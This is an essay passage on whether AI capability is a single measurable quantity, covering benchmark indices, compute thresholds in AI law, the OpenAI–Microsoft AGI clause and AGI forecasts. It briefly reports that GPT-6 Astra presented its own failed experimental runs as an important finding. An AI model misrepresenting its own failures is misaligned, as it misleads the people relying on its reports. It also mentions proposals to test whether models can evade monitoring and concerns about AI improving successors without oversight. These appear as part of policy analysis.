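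One number per model fitted the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation. But the capability estimates were partly based on those scores, so this isn't much of a prediction. A better test used a separate measurement, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimates explained 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark explained 62 per cent.

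So combining many tests gives a better prediction than relying on one, as we would expect if they all partly measured the same thing. Even here, the prediction succeeds partly because capabilities and time horizons both rose steadily over the period.

Ho and colleagues accept that one number does not capture every difference between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found a second component that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

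### Equal scores, unequal work

Profiles like this matter most when two models have similar overall scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee divided Epoch's index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

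Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marks the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65 per cent of these standards in October 2026. The index had predicted this near-tie. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported results for their successors. The two new models were roughly level on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the study met the standard for an employee.

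We shouldn't make too much of a single gap. The October round had only 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*. Two tasks on which one model succeeded completely and the other failed completely would produce a gap of 18 points. One mistake can also spoil a whole task. In October, GPT-6 Astra limited responses to so short a length that 22 per cent of the runs in its experiment produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

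Another composite test reverses the order of the same two models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, even though it is weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, including chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others such as real estate. A law firm and a chip designer could reasonably choose different models, and a tie on Epoch's index would not help either of them decide.

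These reversals are compatible with a large general factor. Suppose that general ability accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across all models, and task-specific abilities account for the other 25 per cent. Suppose also that general ability varies only a third as widely among the leading models, while task-specific abilities vary as much as before. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the general part shrinks to a ninth of its size, and general ability accounts for only 25 per cent of the variance among the leading models. Similarly, height is a large advantage in basketball across the whole population, but a poor guide to which professional is best.

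### Questions that people find easy

To show that a model's abilities are uneven, we need tasks that it fails even though it succeeds at harder ones. A low score alone isn't enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of a set of freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system when the test began. The projects range from architecture to audio, and few human freelancers could do them all either, so the score may be low just because the projects are difficult.

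Ho's formula gives each benchmark one difficulty, which applies to every model. This may work reasonably well for language models, because mostly the same tasks are hard for all of them, but it doesn't work if we include people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The year before, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest. Most people would find the mug question far easier than the contest, yet leading models still sometimes miscount the mugs.

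The five best of the 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when Kelly and colleagues required models to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, these five averaged 85.8 per cent. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The five also got at least one answer right in every family, so many of their failures look more like lapses than missing abilities.

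Across all the models, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. This is partly because Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question only if at least one model had got it wrong in trials, which would select many visual questions if models struggle with pictures. That selection less easily explains why giving models more time to reason improved their answers to text questions much more than their answers to visual ones. If both kinds of question relied on a single ability, we would expect anything that strengthened it to help with both.

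GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse than Fable 5.2 at Epoch's office work, but it had the highest score for consistency, 92.4 per cent, on Google DeepMind's exam of simple questions (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Being reliable on simple questions is evidently a different ability from being good at office work.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". He judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some important areas. He thinks simple errors are no longer the main problem, which fits the high single-try scores on Kelly's exam better than it fits the consistency scores.

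### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking intelligent beings on a single scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that any way of adding up a system's success across different goals and environments is arbitrary.

To measure general intelligence with one number, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, and choose a formula for combining the results. Two equally reasonable scoring systems could give the same machine very different numbers. Using people as the standard makes these choices less obvious but doesn't avoid them. We would count spelling, which apes are very bad at, but leave out abilities people lack, such as detecting electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that seeing, grasping with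 five fingers and solving word puzzles are a single ability, although all of them require intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Image recognition programs, for example, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the inference, which critics often make, that such errors prove the program understands nothing. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might seem just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them, and nobody concludes that people aren't intelligent. They also warn against inferring broad ability from one excellent result, because the other abilities that may go with a high IQ score in people needn't go with it in a machine.

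The claim about arbitrary weights is correct, but it matters less when abilities are strongly correlated. Economists face a similar problem in measuring inflation, because no basket of goods is uniquely right. If all prices rise by about 10 per cent, every sensible basket gives about the same inflation rate, but the choice of basket matters a great deal if fuel doubles in price while food gets cheaper.

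Two indices of AI ability agree more when the benchmarks behind them are more strongly correlated. Suppose two organizations each build an index by averaging five benchmarks, with none in common, and any two of the ten benchmarks correlate at *r*. The correlation between the indices is then 5*r* ÷ (1 + 4*r*). If *r* is 0.66, roughly what Ilić and Gignac's results imply, the indices correlate at 0.91 and will usually agree about which of two models is better. If *r* is only 0.1, they correlate at 0.36 and will often disagree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, and among language models on ordinary benchmarks the correlations are strong.

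A single score can therefore lose information and still predict well. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4o under almost any reasonable weighting of tasks, and it is more likely to do better in a subject on which neither has been tested. But this reply applies only to comparisons among models, on the sorts of tasks that people put into benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a strong case when we ask whether a model is more intelligent than a person. Each is far better than the other at many tasks, so the answer depends almost entirely on how we weight them.

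Good prediction also does not establish a natural kind. If rich developers pay for training in every subject tested, an index will predict their models' scores very well, but it will stop doing so on subjects that no developer has paid to train.

### Results that would favor each side

Researchers could test whether a model has a general ability or a collection of skills that developers paid to train separately. They could take two copies of the model, train one further on competition mathematics, and test both on unrelated tasks such as reading contracts or planning a journey. If the extra training helped with most of these tasks, and training in other subjects had similarly wide effects, that would be good evidence for a mechanism that connects the abilities. If the gains stayed within mathematics, the general factor would seem more likely to reflect where developers had spent their money.

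It would also help to compare models that used the same amount of computing power, came out at about the same time and learned from different data. If general ability is a natural kind, the correlations between abilities should remain under these controls. If they mostly disappeared, they came mainly from shared data or from differences in computing power and release date, much as abilities correlate across children of different ages because older children do better at most things.

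Epoch could test the index more strictly by publishing two sets of predictions before anyone ran a new set of tasks, one based on each model's index score and the other based only on its release date and size. If the natural-kind view is right, the index-based predictions should be clearly more accurate, even on kinds of task that no developer had prepared for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view would gain support if those predictions were barely more accurate, or if the ranking of leading models kept changing from one reasonable index to another on large sets of new tasks. The ranking reversals of November 2026 point toward their view, but they involve two models and a few hundred tasks.

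Even with success in all of these tests, people and models would belong to one kind only if they also found broadly the same things difficult, or at least had abilities that cluster in the same way. The coffee mugs are evidence that they don't find broadly the same things difficult, and a factor calculated only from language models can't establish that people's and models' abilities cluster in the same way.

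## Do borderline cases ever need a yes or no?

Even if people and language models don't form a single kind, we may still want to call some systems intelligent and others not. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes a way to do this without looking inside them. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behavior is often enough

- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
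- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in the light of the system's past dealings with the world.

He offers this as a working test, not a definition, and takes no position on whether intelligence is a natural kind. He accepts that the test may fail in contrived cases such as Block's conversation machine, but it works well in more realistic ones. A program that looks up chess endings isn't general, as we can find out by giving it any other task. Coelho Mollo excludes Deep Blue for the same reason.

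"Often enough" has no exact meaning. The leading models in Kelly's study got nearly all the easy questions right on a single try, but did less well when they had to be consistent. That may be often enough for a quiz partner but not for someone who fills prescriptions. Generality and flexibility also come in degrees, which leaves open whether a system can have too little of them to count as intelligent at all.

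### A threshold or a continuum

Coelho Mollo prefers a conservative view, in which intelligence has a vague threshold, placed wherever it is most useful to science and practice. Only systems above the threshold are intelligent, and some are more intelligent than others. He also considers a liberal view with no threshold, in which most or all living things and machines are intelligent, though most of them only slightly. He thinks this view may suit researchers who look for intelligence in bacteria, fungi and plants.

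Coelho Mollo argues that the liberal option makes the word "intelligent" redundant. Scientists already have the broad word "cognitive", which covers perception, memory and many kinds of learning, and might turn out to apply to bacteria. Calling a bacterium slightly intelligent therefore adds hardly anything to calling it cognitive. Liberals could draw further distinctions, for example between bacteria and ravens, but he thinks their view would then differ from his only in wording.

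His own account weakens the charge of redundancy, because it uses "cognitive" to describe the processes inside a system and "intelligent" to describe what the system does. Two bacteria could both be cognitive even if one copes with many more kinds of change, and a scale of intelligence could express that difference. He also allows that some intelligent systems may not be cognitive, which would be true of many machines if cognition requires an organism that maintains itself. Calling such a machine slightly intelligent can't just mean that it is cognitive.

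A continuum theorist's best answer is probably to compare intelligence with temperature. Hearing that milk has a temperature is uninformative unless we also hear the value, such as 4 degrees. Physicists also benefited from putting ice, blood and molten steel on one scale, because some of the same laws held for all three. If intelligence is similar, researchers who set a threshold may fail to measure the cases below it, which are the simplest and most informative.

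But this answer works only if there is a scale. Chis-Ciure and Levin's scores for different problems aren't comparable, and Coelho Mollo's four features can rank systems differently. If nobody can say whether a bacterium is more or less intelligent than Deep Blue, we learn little by calling either one "slightly intelligent". Coelho Mollo's own threshold has a similar problem, since someone must decide how much flexibility makes up for a lack of generality.

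Coelho Mollo is right that a liberal who draws enough distinctions disagrees with him only about wording. But that isn't a reason to prefer his wording, because the liberal can say the same of him. The two views would differ in substance if something changed at the threshold of generality, for instance if systems above it learned in a way that nobody could have predicted from the systems below it. He doesn't claim this. His threshold is a cut-off that scientists with different purposes could put in different places.

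Scientists can report how flexibly a slime mold behaves without deciding whether it is intelligent, but a regulator has to decide whether a law applies to a particular AI model.

### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". These include testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is a comparison, like "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", and it has borderline cases for the same reason.

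The Act therefore adds a numerical threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, while 10,000 such chips would need less than twelve days.

The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold. Using the threshold doesn't require believing that a model gains a new ability when it crosses it.

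California's law on frontier AI sets a higher threshold. According to the National Law Review, it covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply if the developer and its affiliates also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year. The statutory criteria it lists for the review include whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

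Computing power does well on the first two criteria. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Computing power does less well on the third criterion because outsiders have usually had to estimate how much companies used, and their estimates for the largest models were often much too high.

### How a fixed line loses contact with ability

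A line based on the number of operations assumes that models need more operations to become more capable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws in several jurisdictions relied on this assumption just as companies were finding other ways to improve their models.

For example, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). California's definition of a frontier model excludes those models, although they were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained one larger model, but it wouldn't have to publish a report before releasing the smaller ones, because that duty applies only to frontier models.

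The disclosure also weakens a complaint from the other side. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, had said that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his reasoning that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. Most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold.

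In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN saw this as bad news for international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon need much smaller ones. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26, he reasoned, and newer methods need a third as many, then a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. This is reassuring for a while, but if methods improved threefold every year, a model as capable as Fable 5 would fall below California's threshold after one year and Europe's after a little more than three.

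Regulators could instead measure how much a model has learned from its training. One such measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Better algorithms can produce a lower loss from the same number of operations, so a limit on loss would catch some of the progress that a limit on operations misses.

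Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits in November 2026. Companies would agree on levels of loss and other measurements, and wouldn't go past each level until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal gives these figures:

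| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a certain level of ability, but that a model with a high loss may still exceed it.

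A limit could also change what companies do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic worries a cap on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The correlation between loss and ability would then weaken, partly because a rule had been based on it.

Companies also calculate loss on their own data and in their own units, so a loss of 0.90 at OpenAI needn't mean the same as 0.90 at Anthropic. A common numerical limit would require a common test, much as comparing Legg and Hutter's scores requires a common reference machine.

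### Asking what a model could help someone do

Laboratories' own safety frameworks address people's worries more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, researchers can give novices a simulation of the main steps in an attack and compare how often they succeed with and without the model.

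A framework can have several such thresholds because it governs several decisions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the "Critical" level if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too.

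None of this requires anyone to decide whether the model is intelligent. A laboratory could agree with either Searle or Dennett and run the same test. But the test has its own borderline cases. Suppose 20 per cent of novices complete the simulation without the model and 30 per cent with it. Even if the difference is real, experts could disagree about whether the help was "meaningful".

Anthropic faced a borderline case in May 2025, when it couldn't establish whether Claude Opus 4 had passed its threshold for help with weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it couldn't rule the danger out. Anthropic could therefore act without deciding whether the model had passed the threshold, and the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted the lighter safeguards.

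Such a rule works less well once most models are borderline. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the safety level Anthropic chose for that later model but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and might give the wrong answer for the next generation.

Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss would run into the same difficulty. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants laboratories to score each model's abilities after all its training, check whether it can get past the systems that monitor it, and estimate how far AI is speeding up AI research. This speed-up is close to what Kaplan fears, AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. It is also very hard to measure, even for METR, a group that evaluates AI models and had unusually good access to Anthropic when it tried. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October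 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. As models improve, tests of these abilities may therefore become less decisive just when the decisions that depend on them matter more.

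### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the answer to a question much closer to "Is it intelligent?". In 2019 Microsoft agreed to help sell OpenAI's technology, but only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the companies' attempts to turn this definition into a usable contract term.

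One attempt set a financial threshold. The Information, a news site, reported in 2024 that under an agreement from the year before, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Accountants can count profits, but profits are a strange measure of general intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow but widely needed product, while a highly intelligent system could earn nothing if its maker gave it away.

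In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI said it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The agreement also capped the number of computing operations Microsoft could use if it tried to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before any declaration.

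The payments no longer depend on the panel's verdict. Under new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, they continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though OpenAI can now license them to others. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both infer that the clause is no longer in effect, which seems the most natural reading.

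After the companies made the change, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, with years of payments depending on the answer. The payments no longer depend on it.

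The companies still needed to know when the payments would stop, so they set a date. This meant giving up the original clause's aim of keeping AGI out of Microsoft's commercial license, because the license that runs through 2032 makes no exception for AGI.

### What a mistake costs and what an argument costs

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Rules are easy to apply but sometimes give the wrong result, while standards describe what we want but people can argue about them.

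Suppose a regulator must classify 100 models a year. A limit on operations misclassifies 20 of them. A panel of experts misclassifies only 5, but 30 of its verdicts lead to disputes. If each mistake costs *w* and each dispute costs *d*, the limit costs 20*w* and the panel costs 5*w* + 30*d*. The panel is better if a dispute costs less than half as much as a mistake.

The numbers are invented, and some mistakes do more harm than others. Wrongly exempting a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could be far worse than making a harmless model's developer fill in forms. When the danger is that great, a panel may be worth having even if it is slow and its members often disagree. A crude cutoff may be better when the stakes are mostly money and the parties are likely to sue each other, which is roughly what OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have concluded.

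Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, draw a different line in a similar way. They want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and they accept that no definition can identify exactly which work does so. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also want a definition that experts can apply in the same way even when they disagree about how useful the work is. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would not allow an exemption for safety research.

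A regulator can also use a rule to decide when to apply a standard. If crossing a low limit on operations led only to a test, the test would correct many of the rule's mistakes, and small developers would bear the cost of a test instead of the full set of duties. The European presumption already works a little like this. The limit would still have to fall as algorithms improved, and each reduction would mean testing more models. At some point the limit would exclude so few models that testing them all would cost little more.

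### Does needing a line mean that there is one?

A decision needs a cut-off when the choice is all or nothing and people must know the outcome in advance. A company either releases a model or doesn't, and investors want to know when payments will end. Many other decisions can vary by degree with whatever they depend on. An insurer could charge more for a riskier model without classifying it as dangerous, and a laboratory could add safeguards one at a time as its models improved.

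Yes-or-no decisions require a cut-off even where nature has no boundary, so the need for one is not evidence that a boundary exists. Countries need a voting age, for example, even though people do not suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen.

Where people put their cut-offs could be evidence of a natural boundary, though. A cook, a plumber and a road crew all have their own reasons to care about 0 °C, because water freezes there. If institutions with different purposes had independently drawn their lines at the same level of ability, we might suspect that AI systems change in some way at that level. But Europe and California drew theirs a factor of ten apart, both at round powers of ten, and OpenAI and Microsoft ended up using a year. This is only slight evidence against a natural boundary, since the lawmakers chose a quantity that was easy to count and the companies chose one that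 was impossible to dispute.

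## Which view makes for better AI forecasts?

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace their question about AGI with a date because they only needed to know when some payments would end. A forecaster can't replace the question with a date, because they are trying to find out when AI will match people.

Forecasters can describe an event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and estimate when it will happen. They can also extend a trend, taking something that has changed fairly steadily, such as the length of the tasks that models can do, their score on an index like Epoch's or the cost of completing a task, and assuming it will keep changing in much the same way.

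If intelligence has a sharp boundary, crossing it is the natural event to forecast. But forecasters can predict when AI will reach a given level without believing in such a boundary. We can estimate when a city's population will pass a million without thinking that anything special happens at a million, because everyone agrees on how to count people. For an event forecast, the people who make it and the people who rely on it must agree on what the event is and be able to tell when it has happened.

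A curve forecast works only if the causes of past growth continue and the measured quantity stands in for whatever we care about. Whether intelligence is a natural kind matters for the second condition. If intelligence were one real quantity, as temperature is, we could also use a curve for programming to predict roughly how well AI would do in law. Otherwise, the curve might be useful only for predicting programming ability.

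### One system, three arrival dates

Suppose an AI system scores 140 in mathematics, 90 in office work and 40 in handling physical objects, on scales where a typical person scores 100. Each score rises by 10 points a year. When does the system reach the human level?

A forecaster who cares mostly about mathematics might give the three abilities weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The system's overall score is then 0.6 × 140 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 115, so it has already passed the human level. Another forecaster weights the abilities equally, and a third requires the system to match people at every ability.

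| Rule for combining the scores | Score now | Matches a typical person (100) | Matches a professional who scores 120 on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 115 | 18 months ago | in 6 months |
| Equal weights | 90 | in 1 year | in 3 years |
| Every ability must pass | 40 (the lowest) | in 6 years | in 8 years |

The three forecasters agree on what the system can do now and will be able to do in any future year. Their dates still differ by up to seven and a half years, and no further evidence about AI would reduce that difference.

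The gap depends on how uneven the abilities are and how fast they improve. If each score rose by 30 points a year instead, the strictest forecaster would wait only two years. If the system scored 90 on all three abilities, every rule would give the same answer, one year. We would expect equal scores like these if people and machines shared a single general ability, so large gaps between forecasts based on different definitions suggest that forecasters don't expect AI to develop that way.

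### Two questions, 69 years apart

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap between two definitions that sound almost the same. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

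| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Respondents were also told, for both questions, to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Yet the date forecast for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. Similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 also had gaps of more than sixty years, so the gap wasn't a fluke of one sample.

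Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The occupation group may have answered differently because they had just thought about particular jobs. They first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case may apply the "every ability" rule, while someone who reads "every task" may rely on a general impression, which is closer to an average. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

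Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question made a large difference to the forecasts. Half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, and they put the 50 per cent point for "every task" 17 years away. The other half were given a year and asked for a probability, and their answers implied 34 years.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the survey, recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. This makes sense if both groups of respondents were predicting when the same event would happen and the wording only shifted their answers in different directions. If they had different events in mind, the combined date wouldn't be a forecast of either event.

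### Dating AGI

More recent panels define their event in greater detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Institute surveyed them in April and May 2026. It counts a commercially available system as AGI if it meets two conditions:

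- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median arrival year of 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80 per cent and 2047.

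It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Half of 80 per cent is only 40 per cent. To reach an overall chance of 50 per cent, we need the year by which the experts give a 62.5 per cent chance, assuming AGI arrives this century. They gave 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so that year is about 2057. (This is approximate, because each figure is a separate median.)

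The Institute's definition also depends partly on price. Suppose a system could already do all the work but cost fifty times as much as people. If its cost fell tenfold a year, it would become AGI in a year without learning to do anything new.

Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, not when it would exist. Such a forecast is easy to score by counting votes, but the event depends on people's opinions. If panelists become harder to impress as models improve, the event will come later even if AI progress doesn't slow down. Asking forecasters about one another's opinions has already caused confusion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report from the same panel after readers found that it had misinterpreted such a question.

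A footnote in the 2026 report describes a different event, in which AI outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system that outperformed nine out of ten professionals at everything, but never the best one, would be AGI by the main definition but would not meet the footnote's standard.

In mid-2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. The second date is roughly twenty years earlier than the date the Institute's experts gave for AGI at about the same time. Metaculus users and the Institute's experts are different groups of people, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

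Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists the criteria for the later milestone. The system must pass a Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must score at least 75 per cent in every subject of a large set of exam questions, with an average of 90 per cent, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Given a suitable robot body, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. This is an "every ability" definition, so a system that programmed brilliantly but couldn't assemble the model wouldn't qualify.

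The weaker milestone has four criteria, including a Turing test, the mathematics section of an American college admission exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. Blockchain News reported in February 2026 that Ethan Mollick considered several of the criteria already met. If the Atari game is the last criterion to be met, the milestone's date may depend mainly on when someone chooses to have a leading model play it.

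A commenter on another prediction market, *AGI When?*, had a similar complaint about relying on a Turing test. Somebody has to organize the test, and companies train their leading models not to pose as human, so the market could stay unresolved for years after models became able to pass.

Neither Metaculus question has resolved, so neither forecast has a score yet. The weaker milestone refers to a Turing test good enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a competition for conversational programs. Metaculus asked about that medal in a related question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. When the question closed in March 2025, the site resolved it as "Ambiguous".

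Leaving the event undefined makes scoring harder still. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), contrasts this with Benaich's usual practice of scoring his predictions every year and, when a prediction has several conditions, requiring all of them to come true. He can't apply that rule to a prediction with no stated conditions.

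Vagueness also lets people move the criterion in whichever direction suits them. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* criticizes businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters and usually justify the promise by setting a much lower bar than doing any intellectual task a person can. It mentions high-school students who avoid certain subjects because they think AGI will soon make those subjects pointless. A skeptic can instead add a requirement each time a model meets the last one.

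### A curve measured in hours

The best-known curve avoids the word "intelligence" altogether. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail at it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, then has each model try the same tasks several times. It fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

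chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time that a human expert needs, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls off. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour. These are human hours, and the model itself usually works several times faster.

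When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

To extend the curve, we also need a growth rate. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently, and will probably slow down again in 2026 or 2027. Starting from the May figure, the two rates give these dates:

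| Growth | 8-hour tasks | 2,000-hour tasks (about a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | March 2027 | spring 2032 |
| Tenfold a year | October 2026 | early 2029 |

The Institute's median expert expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, so both groups expected much slower progress than even the slower rate.

### How much the hours depend on METR's choices

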